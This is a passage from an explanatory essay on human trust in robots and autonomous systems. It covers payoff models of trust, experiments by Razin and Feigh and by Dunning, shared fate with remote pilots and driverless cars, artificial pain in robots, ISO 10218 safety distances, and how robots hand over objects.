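*Reflexive control* is how much her own choice changes her payoff, averaged over the two things the car might do:

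$$RC_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{11}+A_{12})-(A_{21}+A_{22})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-50-(-20)\big] = -15$$

*Fate control* is how much the car's behaviour changes her payoff, averaged over her two choices:

$$FC_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{11}+A_{21})-(A_{12}+A_{22})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0-(-70)\big] = 35$$

*Bilateral control*, or joint control, is how much she gains when her choice matches the car's behaviour, so that she either trusts a reliable car or refuses a faulty one:

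$$BC_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{11}+A_{22})-(A_{12}+A_{21})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[80-(-150)\big] = 115$$

Razin and Feigh divide all of these by 100, the size of her most extreme payoff, to get −0.15, 0.35 and 1.15. If the car were equally likely to work or fail, she would do slightly better by driving herself. But joint control is by far the largest of the three, so she most needs calibrated trust, which means that judging the car's reliability correctly matters far more than whether she leans towards trust or distrust.

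Exposure and improvement both hold exactly when fate control and joint control are each larger than the absolute value of reflexive control. Here 0.35 and 1.15 are both above 0.15, so the driver's decision counts as one about trust. This rule fits the idea that complete control removes the need for trust.

The decision does not meet Wagner's third condition, however. If she drives herself, her payoff differs by 80 points depending on what the car would have done, so driving herself is not free of risk. Razin and Feigh's looser conditions seem better here, because how much a person loses by refusing a self-driving car depends on how good the car is.

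To decide, she also needs to know how reliable the car has to be. She breaks even when its chance of working is

$$\tau = \frac{A_{22}-A_{12}}{A_{11}+A_{22}-A_{12}-A_{21}} = \frac{130}{230} \approx 0.57$$

This is Coleman's threshold, $L/(G+L)$, with a small change. In his version, the trustor compares both results with a single starting point. Here, she compares each result with what she would get by not trusting the car, which depends on whether the car works. If it works, trusting it gets her 50 points instead of −50, a gain of 100. If it fails, trusting it gets her −100 instead of 30, a loss of 130.

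The threshold is low partly because driving herself is dangerous too. If she could always get 30 points by driving herself, trusting a reliable car would gain her only 20 more, and the threshold would rise to 130/150, or about 0.87. It is also low because, in this illustration, a crash in a car she trusted is only twice as bad as a good journey is good. Nobody should get into a real car that works 57% of the time.

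Razin and Feigh also calculate a *trust index*, which they adapt from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples:

$$TI = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{RC_A}{2\,FC_A} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{0.15}{0.70} \approx 0.29$$

They call trust freely given when the index is between 0.5 and 1, and forced or coerced when it is between 0 and 0.5. "Coerced" seems too strong for this driver, since nobody is making her use the car. An index of 0.29 means that her own choice, taken by itself, favors not trusting the car, but the car's reliability affects her payoff more, in the other direction.

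Good alternatives lower the index. Suppose a new bus service makes not trusting the car worth 20 points more to her, whether or not the car is reliable. Reflexive control falls to −0.35, the threshold rises to about 0.65 and the index drops to zero. The improvement condition no longer holds, because she now does as well by avoiding a faulty car as by trusting a reliable one.

The car also has payoffs in this example. It gets 30 for working when she trusts it and −50 for failing, so it has no temptation to fail. If she doesn't trust it, it gets 20 if it is reliable and −10 if it is not. (Razin and Feigh's published values for the car's three kinds of control follow from −20 rather than 20, but the car has no temptation either way.) Razin and Feigh say these payoffs could belong to the car itself or to its owners, manufacturers, designers or insurers. Since the payoffs represent things like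 reputation and sales, it is hard to see how they could belong to the car.

### What predicted trust in the experiments

Razin and Feigh first tested these variables on data from a competition in which researchers had tried to predict people's choices in games. In the competition, 116 students played 240 games in anonymous pairs, changing partners each time, and received money according to the result of one randomly chosen game. Razin and Feigh kept the 106 games that met the exposure and improvement conditions, whether or not the trustee had a temptation. They fitted their models to 47 of these games and used the other 59 to check the models' predictions.

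For those 59 games, predictions based on pure self-interest had a mean squared error of 0.043 for the trustors' choices. The best model using interdependence variables had an error of 0.014. It relied on the trust index and on the trustee's reflexive control, which is how much the trustee's own choice changes the trustee's payoff:

$$RC_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(B_{11}+B_{21})-(B_{12}+B_{22})\big]$$

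In the competition games, if the trustor did not trust, neither player's payoff depended on what the trustee would have done. This makes $B_{21}$ equal to $B_{22}$, so the trustee's reflexive control is half of $B_{11} - B_{12}$, which is temptation with its sign reversed. The trust index becomes $G/(G+L)$, or one minus Coleman's threshold. The students therefore behaved much as if they were asking whether the trustee had a reason to betray them and whether trusting was a good bet.

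So people consider temptation when they decide whom to trust, even though it may not be part of trust itself. They did not require a trustee to have no temptation. When the temptation was slight, the trust index alone predicted their choices. One of the models also included a sizeable general bias towards trusting that the payoffs did not explain.

The competition involved only people, so Razin and Feigh ran a second experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each participant considered eight of the 34 scenarios, half with a human trustee and half with a machine. The full set covered nine kinds of risk, including financial loss, loss of privacy and physical harm. In some scenarios, participants decided whether to take part in a drug trial or let a stranger watch their luggage. In others, they decided whether to ride in a self-driving car or follow a robot's directions during a fire. Each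 scenario came with a short description and a table of largely random payoffs.

The same variables predicted trust in people and in machines, and the models fitted the two sets of decisions about equally well. Joint control mattered most, followed by the trustee's reflexive control and then the trust index. Razin and Feigh take this as evidence that one theory can cover trust in both, without assuming that people trust machines by imagining them to be kind or fair.

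The models fit the decisions used to build them much better than they predicted new ones. One model reproduced every decision in the data, but when Razin and Feigh tested the same method on decisions they had held back, it was wrong about 38% of the time. The best method was wrong on about 35% of new decisions, compared with 45% for predictions from self-interest alone. These error rates combine human and machine trustees, so the evidence that people decide to trust the two in similar ways comes from how well the models fit the decisions used to build them.

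The experiment may also have made trusting a person and trusting a machine look more alike than they are. Most participants said they paid more attention to the payoff table than to the description, and people comparing numbers in a table may hardly notice whether those numbers concern a friend or a drone. Participants were in no danger and had no time limit. Most spent two to four minutes on each scenario, far longer than people would want to spend when deciding whether to follow a robot out of a burning building.

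### Asking the same questions about both

Researchers can also compare trust in people and robots by asking participants to rate both, but many questionnaires suit only one. A question about sincerity makes little sense for a robotic forklift, and scales designed for machines may omit qualities that people value in a human driver.

*Mortal vs. Machine* (2025), an article in the journal *Robotics*, proposes ten statements that people can rate for either a human or a robot. Five concern ability, such as whether the human or robot is reliable. The other five concern *value congruence*, which replaces integrity and means that the human or robot weighs competing aims as the person trusting it would. In the article's example, a robot delivering medicine on a children's ward gave the right doses, but nurses overrode it because it put speed ahead of quiet and kept waking the children. Similarly,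 a robot holding a climber's rope could be very capable but give too much priority to keeping the climb moving.

Value congruence plays a similar role to the trustee's payoffs in the trust game, since both concern which outcomes the trustee's actions favour. But a person can judge a robot's priorities from its behaviour without deciding whether the robot wants anything.

The questionnaire leaves out benevolence, on the grounds that current robots cannot have genuine goodwill. In earlier research, respondents marked nearly half of the questions about benevolence as not applicable to robots. *Mortal vs. Machine* therefore treats a judgement that a robot has goodwill as a judgement about the people behind it.

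This makes the comparison fairer in one way, but it also leaves what may be the biggest difference unmeasured. A climber could give her partner and a robot identical scores on all ten statements while believing that only her partner cares whether she gets home. One of the statements, about whether the robot "is fair in its dealings with others", also seems to bring back the moral language that the article was meant to avoid. The article reports no new data, and the questionnaire had not been fully validated at publication.

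### Trusting out of respect

Payoff tables and ratings are both based on the assumption that trust depends on what the trustor expects the trustee to do. Dunning, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Trust at Zero Acquaintance*, argue that trust in strangers has more to do with respect. They think people trust a stranger partly because refusing would imply that the stranger is dishonest, and people feel they ought not to insult someone that way.

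People trust strangers more than their own beliefs seem to justify. In the two studies of the five-dollar game, participants thought on average that the stranger had a 45% or 59% chance of returning the money. But to gamble five dollars to win ten, they said they would need an average chance of winning of 62% or 75%. Judging by each person's own answers, only 30% should have trusted the stranger, about half as many as did.

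The most direct test of the respect explanation compared games in which the stranger decided whether to return the money with games in which the stranger had to flip a coin and follow the result. The coin slightly improved participants' odds of getting the money back, yet the share who trusted fell from 67% to 44%. Participants also said that keeping their money was less rude when a coin would decide. These results are hard to explain if people care only about those odds.

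Participants' feelings are consistent with this. Across the 2014 studies, how tense or guilty people expected to feel about withholding trust explained 13% of the variation in their choices, compared with 9% for their expectation of getting money back. Of those who trusted, 41% said they did not want to or had mixed feelings. Participants trusted just as often when their decision was completely private, so they do not seem to have been protecting their reputations.

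Dunning and colleagues later gave students the same payoffs in two formats. One was an ordinary trust game. In the other, both players chose at the same time between options with neutral labels such as "Up" and "Down". Across two studies, 63% and 56% of students trusted their partner in the trust game, but only 31% and 36% chose the equivalent option in the other format. Students were somewhat more optimistic about their partners in the trust game, but not enough to explain the gap. Many were puzzled to hear afterwards that the two games were essentially the same.

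If this account is right, we would expect people to trust a robot less than a person who seems equally reliable. Someone who turns down a robot's offer to hold the rope does not question anyone's honesty, except perhaps its makers'. A robot is more like the stranger with the coin, because the outcome depends on a mechanism rather than on someone's character. Razin and Feigh accept that trust in robots would need a completely separate theory if Dunning and colleagues are correct, but they think it more likely that the two kinds of trust work in similar ways.

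There is already some evidence against the prediction. In Xie and colleagues' drone game, people who believed they had a human partner did not delegate to that partner significantly more often. However, the partner was choosing where to send a drone, so declining that help may not have felt like much of an insult. Trust games against robots are a more direct test. The prediction would also fail if people felt obliged to be polite to robots.

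If people trust robots less for this reason, they may not be making a mistake. Someone who accepts a lift from an exhausted friend because it would be awkward to refuse has learned nothing about whether the friend will stay awake. Wagner and colleagues make a similar point about the trust fall: a person may lean back because social pressure makes it feel like the only option. A passenger who could refuse a driverless car without embarrassment would be freer to consider whether it was safe.

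In the five-dollar game, participants who trusted a stranger out of respect did better than their own pessimistic estimates implied, because between 79% and 90% of strangers chose to return the money. But the most common reason participants gave for trusting was that they were risking only five dollars. Nobody has shown that respect for a stranger would persuade a climber to risk a twenty-metre fall.

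## Does it matter that a robot cannot be injured?

A taxi driver who crashes will probably be injured along with his passenger, so he has a reason to drive carefully even if he dislikes her and nobody would blame him for the crash. This is shared fate, which means that the same accident would hurt both the person who trusts and the person she trusts. A driverless taxi cannot be injured, so its passenger needs some other reason to expect it to drive carefully.

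### Being careful for one's own sake

In *Designing Mutually Vulnerable Human-Robot Interaction*, Daus (2021) gives the example of a crew sailing a small boat through a storm. Anyone who endangers the boat could drown with everyone else, so each sailor can count on the others not to sink it. Daus calls this mutual vulnerability and argues that writers on trust have mostly overlooked it. The definition by Rousseau and colleagues, for instance, requires only the trustor to be vulnerable.

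The political scientist Russell Hardin gave the best-known account of trust based on the trustee's interests. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argues that one person trusts another when she thinks it is in his interest to take her interests seriously. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, because the trustee's interests include hers. Usually he has this interest because he wants the relationship to continue, though he may also love her or want to protect his reputation. A driver who hopes a passenger will book him every week fits this account well.

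Sharing a passenger's fate is slightly different from wanting her business. A driver who avoids crashes only to protect himself would drive the same way with an empty back seat. His interests coincide with the passenger's, but he is not taking hers into account, and Hardin does not count coinciding interests alone as trust. The difference matters when their interests diverge. Fear for his own life gives the driver no reason to check that the rear seat belts work, whereas a driver who wants her business would check them.

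A simple calculation shows how much shared fate can affect a trustee's choices. Suppose driving fast gains the trustee 5, perhaps in extra fares, and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. A self-interested trustee compares that gain with the expected loss, which is the loss from a crash multiplied by the added chance of one.

| Trustee | Loss counted from a crash | Expected loss | Gain from haste | Choice |
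|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the car | 10,000 (own injury) | 10 | 5 | Holds back |
| Remote operator | 1,000 (penalty) | 1 | 5 | Hurries |
| Robot that counts only speed | 0 | 0 | 5 | Hurries |
| Robot that also counts the passenger's injury | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | Holds back |

Any loss above 5,000 is enough to deter haste, since 5,000 × 0.001 = 5. A penalty of 6,000 would therefore deter a remote operator who was in no physical danger. But if the authorities punished only half of all crashes, the penalty would have to be above 10,000. A driver who is injured in a crash suffers that loss whether or not anyone investigates or takes him to court, and he cannot avoid it by arguing his case.

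Shared fate has limits even in this example. It depends on the driver's own estimate of the danger, so if he thinks hurrying adds only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, he expects to lose only 1 and hurries. He also counts only his own injury. With three passengers who would each lose 10,000, the four people's total expected loss from hurrying is 40, but the driver weighs only his own 10, so he would hurry if he stood to gain 12. Self-interest makes him about as careful with passengers as he would be alone, and some drivers are not very careful when alone.

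A robot's designers decide how much each outcome counts in its objective. They could include injuries to everyone in the car, which a selfish driver would not do, but they could also give injuries too little weight or forget some kind of harm. Haste improves the robot's score only if they reward speed. The passenger can't see these weights, whereas she can safely guess that most human drivers want to stay alive.

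### Do remote pilots take more risks?

Remote piloting looks like a good test of the argument because the pilot is human but would not be hurt in a crash. *Remote control* (Joslin, 2021), an article for the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine, discusses proposals for airliners with one pilot on board and another on the ground, who would take over if the first became incapacitated. The pilot on the ground would then decide how much risk to accept on the passengers' behalf without sharing it.

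Joslin thinks remote pilots have shown a detached attitude to safety and flown unnecessarily risky manoeuvres. As evidence, he quotes transcripts from crashes of uncrewed US military aircraft. In one, someone complains that the aircraft is climbing like a pig and then remarks, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky." The worry is still current, and DroneLife (2026) lists the "absence of shared fate" among the problems drone pilots face.

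The transcripts are striking, but nobody was on board those aircraft. It is reasonable to be calmer about losing an empty aircraft than one full of people, so someone who jokes while a drone falls might behave very differently with 150 passengers on board.

Joslin also reports, without naming the studies, that remote pilots fly less aggressively when their control station moves with the aircraft, which gives them a sensation of sharing its fate. The idea goes back at least to *Development of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Piloting System with Integrated Motion Cueing* (Hing and Oh, 2008), which describes a moving cockpit on the ground, connected to sensors for a model aeroplane so that the pilot would feel the plane pitch, roll and turn.

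Hing and Oh's idea of shared fate was a hypothesis that came out of discussions with cognitive psychologists. They planned to study whether the moving cockpit changed how much risk pilots took, but they had not yet tested any pilots. Their first results were about the equipment. In one test, the cockpit followed a hand-tilted sensor fairly well, with some lag.

Other researchers later tested people. In *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*, Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues had 12 people fly a small quadcopter from a moving simulator to find out whether motion made them more aware of what the aircraft was doing. *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014) describes an experiment that varied the strength of the motion while people tried to hover a simulated vehicle, and measured their performance and how much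 they moved the control stick. Both studies are about how well people fly, and neither measure of hovering shows how much danger a pilot is prepared to accept.

Even if a moving cockpit did make remote pilots fly more gently, fear might not be the reason. Hing and Oh point out that pilots in ordinary aircraft feel the forces of a manoeuvre and ease off when these seem too high. A moving cockpit gives a remote pilot the same information, though a crash would not injure them.

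Accident rates are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Hobbs's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* reports that in 2015 accidents destroyed 4.0 of the US Air Force's MQ-9 drones per 100,000 flying hours, about ten times the rate of 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. Hobbs attributes the higher accident rates of remotely piloted aircraft partly to uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, and partly to designers who paid too little attention to the people using them. Remote pilots can't hear hail or smell smoke, and one apparently didn't know that his aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. Over a satellite link, a pilot may also wait a second or more to see the effect of a command.

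Hobbs also describes remote pilots who were careful even though a crash would not have hurt them. In one case, a crew taking over a flight checked the aircraft's emergency route and found that it was out of date. If the aircraft had lost radio contact, that route would have taken it into high ground.

So remote pilots may well take more risks because they are safe, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

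### Why passengers want a pilot on board

Passengers prefer to have a pilot on board. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025) surveyed 312 people. Only 23% said they would definitely or probably board an aircraft without a pilot, and 61% said they were unlikely to. When asked to suppose that such aircraft had a better safety record than piloted ones, 78% said they were likely or highly likely to fly on one.

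That difference suggests that most of them wanted evidence of safety more than someone at the front who would die with them. But the two wishes are compatible, because a good enough safety record reduces the need for any particular reason to expect care, such as the pilot's own danger. The survey is weak evidence about passengers in general, because the researchers recruited people online and through social media, and 93% of respondents were between 18 and 34. They also questioned 15 professional pilots, 80% of whom opposed removing pilots altogether. One wrote that doing so "removes the conscience of the flight", which sounds more like a point about caring than about sharing the risk of a crash.

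In a survey commissioned by the Air Line Pilots Association, nearly 80% of US adults said that remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. A representative of the association reported this in an opinion piece in Fortune (2024). Pilots have an obvious interest in the result, but academic studies have found similar attitudes. *Indian and American Consumer Perceptions of Cockpit Configuration Policy* found that people were strongly against having both pilots on the ground.

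To learn whether shared fate explains this, we need studies that compare different ways of removing the pilot from the cockpit. *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions* (Rice, Kraemer and colleagues, 2014) asked 201 people to imagine a flight controlled by a pilot in the cockpit, a fully autonomous computer or a human pilot on the ground. Participants rated their comfort, trust and willingness on a scale from −3 to +3. They rated the pilot in the cockpit positively and the other two negatively, with almost no difference between the computer and the pilot on the ground.

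This result is hard to explain by distrust of computers alone, because participants viewed the remote pilot no more favourably than the machine, even though the pilot has human judgement. Neither would be in the crash, but both also depend on unfamiliar technology, and participants may have imagined a hacker or a broken radio link. American participants disliked both options more than Indian participants did, so attitudes to new technology or to authority probably matter as well.

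In the NASA study *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility Transportation*, Chancey and Politowicz (2020) gave 200 people a description of an air taxi service, with five versions that differed in where the pilot was and how much of the flying was automatic. In the two most similar versions, a single pilot was entirely responsible for the aircraft, either from on board or from the ground. Trust in the pilot averaged 68 out of 100 when the pilot was on board and 57 when the pilot was on the ground. The researchers estimated that this lower trust reduced people's intention to use the service by about 13 points.

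The researchers then divided trust into performance, process and purpose, the three grounds that Lee and See proposed for trust in machines. Moving the pilot to the ground reduced people's intention to fly by lowering their trust in the pilot's process and purpose, with no clear effect through performance. Participants seemed to doubt how and why the remote pilot was doing the job more than how well. We would expect this if shared fate mattered to them, because shared fate concerns the pilot's motive rather than skill.

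Shared fate does not explain other results from the same experiment as well. In a third version, automation on the aircraft helped the remote pilot. This pilot was in no more danger than the remote pilot without help, yet people's average intention to use the service was 57, compared with 47 for the remote pilot without help and 56 for a pilot on board. If shared fate were the main concern, automation should not have made up for the lack of it.

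Ozyurek asked 52 student pilots whether they would fly near large uncrewed aircraft and found no significant difference between remotely piloted and fully autonomous ones. AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* contrasts this 2026 result with a 2022 study in which professional pilots were more willing to fly near automated air taxis with a human pilot aboard than near ones monitored remotely. That preference may reflect shared danger, since a pilot aboard the other aircraft would probably also die in a mid-air collision, but it may also reflect that pilot's ability to see out of the window.

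None of these studies separates the effect of shared fate on trust from the effect of doubts about the technology. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft removes the shared danger but also adds a radio link, a delay and a narrower view. A better experiment would describe a pilot who sits among the passengers but flies using the same screens and radio link as a pilot on the ground. If people trusted that pilot more than the one on the ground, the equipment would be unlikely to explain the difference.

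People can still have doubts even when someone shares the danger. The life of an airliner's only pilot depends on the flight, but *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (Stewart and Harris) found that passengers still worried about that pilot's health and workload, as well as the technology.

### Trust without shared danger

People often trust someone who would not be hurt if something went wrong. A surgeon is not injured when an operation goes wrong, and a climber's partner who lets go of the rope while standing on the ground will probably be unhurt. *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hannibal and Weiss, 2022) describes a more extreme case, a 1980 performance by the artists Marina Abramović and Ulay. For about four minutes, they held a drawn bow between them with the arrow pointing at her heart,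 so the arrow endangered her but not Ulay. Abramović later called the performance "the ultimate portrait of trust".

These trustees usually have something else to lose. Daus treats a doctor and patient as mutually vulnerable because a failed treatment could end the doctor's career and the patient's life. Mutual vulnerability in this sense is broader than shared fate, since the two people can lose different things as long as the same event causes both losses.

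Laws can create such a stake. Daus finds this idea in the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that an agreement between two people is void on any reasonable suspicion unless some power can force both to keep it. Once a ruler punishes people who break their promises, breaking one endangers the person who made it as well as the person relying on it. The remote operator's penalty in the example of the hurried driver works this way, although it was too small.

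Shared fate can also fail to protect people. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. The danger of a crash deters only a pilot who wants to live. Joslin treats Germanwings as the exception to the case for a pilot on board, because someone on the ground could conceivably have saved the passengers by disabling the cockpit controls and landing the plane.

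Sharing a danger protects the trustor only while the trustee cannot escape alone. If the trustee can, the danger can even be a reason to abandon the trustor. In 1985, Simon Yates was lowering his injured partner, Joe Simpson, down a mountain in Peru when Simpson went over an edge and was left hanging. Simpson's weight was slowly pulling Yates off the slope, and Yates cut the rope. Simpson survived and has always defended the decision.

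Sharing someone's danger is different from knowing what pain is, caring about the person or fearing punishment, though they are easy to confuse. All four can make people careful, and people often have all four at once, but some can be present without the others.

Knowing what pain is helps people notice what might hurt. A nurse who has been hurt by a badly placed needle may be gentler with patients. But the same knowledge makes torturers better at causing pain. People born unable to feel pain can still learn that hot water scalds others and take care not to spill it.

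Caring about the person at risk gives a trustee a reason to protect them even when nobody is watching and the trustee is safe, as is usually true of the person a climber relies on. It would also have prevented the Germanwings crash, where shared danger could not deter a co-pilot who intended to die. Fear of punishment can restrain someone who does not care about the victim, but only if he expects to be caught and to survive.

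Existing robots probably have none of these reasons to be careful, but they also lack some of the reasons people are careless. A robot holding a rope does not get cold hands or look away to check a phone. So a robot that can't be injured won't necessarily be careless. But people who don't know the robot lose one of the few things they could otherwise take for granted, so someone has to give them other evidence that it will be careful.

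### Cars that choose between passenger and pedestrian

Drivers have never shared much of the danger they pose to pedestrians. A driver behind an airbag will usually survive a collision that kills someone on foot, and if the only way to avoid the collision is to swerve into a wall, the driver's own safety is a reason not to swerve. A driverless car has no life to protect, so its designers or lawmakers must decide whose safety takes priority.

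Suppose that a pedestrian steps into the road too late for the car to stop. If the car stays in its lane, the pedestrian has a 50% chance of dying. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger has a 10% chance of dying. A car that counts both lives equally will swerve. If it counts the passenger's life as $w$ times as important as the pedestrian's, it will swerve only when

$$0.5 > 0.1w$$

which means that $w$ has to be below 5. A selfish human driver, alone in the car, gives the pedestrian's life no weight, so he stays in his lane.

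In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked people whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passengers to save pedestrians. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars, but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers whatever the harm to others. They preferred to ride in a car that behaved as though it shared their fate, even though such a car would be more dangerous to them as pedestrians.

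Such clear-cut dilemmas are very rare, and braking is nearly always the best response. The same weighting matters more in ordinary driving, where the software sets how fast a car passes a row of parked vans or how much room it leaves a cyclist. Passing closer may save the passenger two seconds and slightly raise the chance of killing the cyclist. Human drivers make this trade-off without stating a number, but a car's software has to handle it consistently. A regulator can at least inspect how the software does this, though a cyclist can't tell how much weight an approaching car's software gives to her life.

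### Giving a robot something to lose

One response is to make robots vulnerable. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors. Such a robot would have to keep its condition within safe limits, much as a living body regulates its temperature. Man and Damasio suggest that a machine whose survival was at stake might develop something equivalent to feelings, and that this could help it behave sensibly in situations its designers had not foreseen.

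Engineers have built much simpler versions of pain. A robot with electronic skin can measure pressure and pull its arm back when the pressure passes a threshold, much as a person pulls a hand away from a hot pan. The robot doesn't need to suffer for this reflex to be useful.

Hannibal and Weiss found that experiments on vulnerability and trust in robots had all treated vulnerability as something a robot expresses in words. The results they review are mixed. In one study, people liked a robot more when it disclosed its feelings, but felt less in control of their data. In another, people found a robot less trustworthy when it blamed itself for problems during a navigation task. A robot that talks about its weaknesses still has nothing to lose, so if such talk raised trust, it could easily produce overtrust.

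Hannibal and Weiss want researchers to study robots' actual vulnerabilities, and they interviewed eight leading roboticists to identify them. One problem they discuss is that people may treat robots maliciously. This is a real weakness, but it has little to do with whether a robot will look after someone.

A robot's vulnerability can work like shared fate only if the same event would harm both the robot and the person. Daus argues that a manager who admits to being afraid of demotion gives employees no reason to trust her, because they don't share that risk. Similarly, a robot at the foot of a cliff might have skin that registers every scratch, but the climber's fall would not scratch it. Artificial pain would be closer to shared fate in a car, where the same crash could damage the sensors and injure the passenger. Even then, engineers with a copy of the car's software can install it in another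 car the next day.

The more serious objection is that a robot that protects itself may fail to protect people. A rope running fast through a belayer's hand can burn the skin, and the pain may make him let go. A robot with artificial pain in its gripper could also let go. Suppose it counts heat damage to the gripper as a loss of 50 and serious injury to the climber as a loss of 10,000. It will hold on only if it estimates that letting go has more than a 1 in 200 chance of injuring her, since 50/10,000 = 1/200. If it wrongly registers that she has already reached a ledge, it will drop her to save its gripper. A robot that gave no weight to its own condition would have no reason to risk letting go.

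Man and Damasio anticipate the worry that machines with feelings might be dangerous, and suggest that a robot should also have empathy, so that harm to a person feels bad to the robot. But then people would be protected mainly by the robot's empathy, not by its ability to be hurt. If designers know how to make injury to a climber count in a robot's decisions, they could do so without giving the robot pain of its own. The best reply is probably that a creature with real feelings would recognise kinds of harm that no designer had listed. Nobody has built such a robot, so this remains a guess. If someone did build a robot that could truly suffer, they would be exposing it to harm in order to reassure the people who rely on it.

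### Limiting what a robot can do

Daus argues that a robot's expressions of vulnerability are not enough for a good relationship with it. The robot also has to perceive when a person is vulnerable and adjust its behaviour. He has companion robots in mind, but some factory machines already do a basic version of this by slowing down when someone comes near.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers two ways for robots and people to share a space without a fence. One is to monitor the distance between them so that the robot always has room to stop before it touches anyone. The other is to allow contact but limit its force and pressure.

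The required distance between a person and a robot depends on how far each can travel before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards her at 1.0 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then slows to a stop at a constant rate over 0.3 seconds.

- The person keeps walking for the whole 0.4 seconds and covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
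- The robot moves at full speed while it reacts and covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m.
- While braking, it moves at half its original speed on average and covers 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m.

The total is 0.89 m, so the robot must start to react before the person gets any closer than that. In symbols, with speeds $v_p$ and $v_r$ for the person and robot, reaction time $t_1$ and braking time $t_2$, the distance is

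$$S = v_p(t_1 + t_2) + v_r t_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_r t_2$$

A real installation needs more space than this. The sensors may measure the position of the person or the robot inaccurately, and a person's hand may be well inside the danger zone before the sensors detect them. Allowing 0.1 m for measurement errors and 0.85 m for an outstretched arm would raise the distance to 1.84 m, more than twice the original figure.

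Most of the 0.89 m comes from the person's movement. Halving the robot's speed without changing its braking time would save only about 13 cm, whereas halving the braking time would save about 32 cm. If she ran at 3 metres per second instead of walking, the robot would need 1.45 m before any allowances.

The limits on force work differently, because they allow the robot to touch people. They are based on human pain, although the robot feels none. Earlier guidance, which the 2025 edition absorbed, set separate limits for different parts of the body, using tests of how much pressure volunteers could take before it began to hurt.

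Neither method requires the robot to care about anyone or to have anything to lose, so both are better substitutes for shared fate than artificial pain is, at least in a factory. They work even if the software that plans the robot's movements has a badly chosen objective, provided that a separate safety system can stop the arm. Like a fence, they reduce a worker's need to trust the robot, although she still depends on whoever measured the braking time.

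But many robots would be useless if they were always slow and weak. A self-driving car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 15 m to stop, even if it reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes hard, and it can't keep that distance from everyone on a pavement. Limits on force also do little to protect someone when a robot is handing them a knife, because a sharp blade can cut with hardly any force.

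These limits protect people from a robot that moves too fast or pushes too hard, but they could make the climber less safe. The robot holding her rope has to grip it hard within a fraction of a second of her fall, and a robot too slow and gentle to hurt anyone would let her hit the ground.

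## How do people and robots show each other what they will do?

A cook who takes a knife from a colleague needs to know when the colleague will let go. The knife may fall if the colleague lets go too early, and if he holds on too long, the cook may tug at it and cut one of them. People rarely discuss this because they can usually tell from the other person's gaze, movements and grip. A robot that hands over a knife has to send and read similar signals with a very different body.

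### Passing a knife

*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how people pass things to each other and how well robots can do the same. When a cook's colleague passes her a knife, the exchange starts well before both of them are touching it. She asks for the knife, or he offers it. As he picks it up, he looks at the place he is about to grip, and people are good at reading intentions from where someone looks. He turns towards her and stretches out his arm, which shows that he is offering the knife and not about to chop with it. He holds it with the handle towards her, partly for safety and partly because it is a social convention, so holding out the blade could make her misread his intention. Talking is useful for starting the handover, but it can make coordination worse if people have to divide their attention between listening and watching.

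When one person hands another a knife, they coordinate mainly by touch once the receiver takes hold of the handle. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (2023) describes how the giver loosens their grip as the receiver tightens theirs, then lets go completely after judging that the receiver's hold is stable. Until then, the giver grips harder than necessary. Ortenzi and colleagues conclude that the giver looks after the object's safety while the receiver controls the timing. The faster the receiver reaches for the knife, the faster the giver releases it. A heavy pan takes longer to hand over.

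A robot can take part in each of these steps, but people may also see signals in movements that have some other cause.

| Signal | Can a robot send it? | Can a robot read it? | What people may misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Yes, if it has a head or eyes | Roughly, from the direction of a person's head | A head that turns to aim a camera looks attentive |
| Posture | Yes, by holding out the handle | Partly, with cameras | An arm that has stopped halfway looks like an offer |
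| Reach | Yes | Yes, by tracking the hand | A pause for computation looks like hesitation |
| Grip | Yes, through the object | Yes, with force sensors | A fixed grip feels like reluctance |
| Release | Yes | Yes, with force sensors | A slow release feels deliberate |
| Speech | Yes | Usually | A fluent sentence suggests that the robot can do what it describes |

Robot gaze seems to help. In studies that Ortenzi and colleagues review, people reached for the object sooner and found the handover more natural when the robot used gaze. But a human giver has to look at the knife to pick it up, whereas a robot may see through a camera in its wrist instead of its eyes, so its designers can point the eyes anywhere.

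Timing can also affect people more than it should. In one experiment, a robot handing over an object deliberately delayed letting go. People then paid more attention to its head and were more likely to follow the suggestions it made with head movements. A slow sensor could cause the same delay by accident, and the person taking the object would have no way to tell whether it was deliberate.

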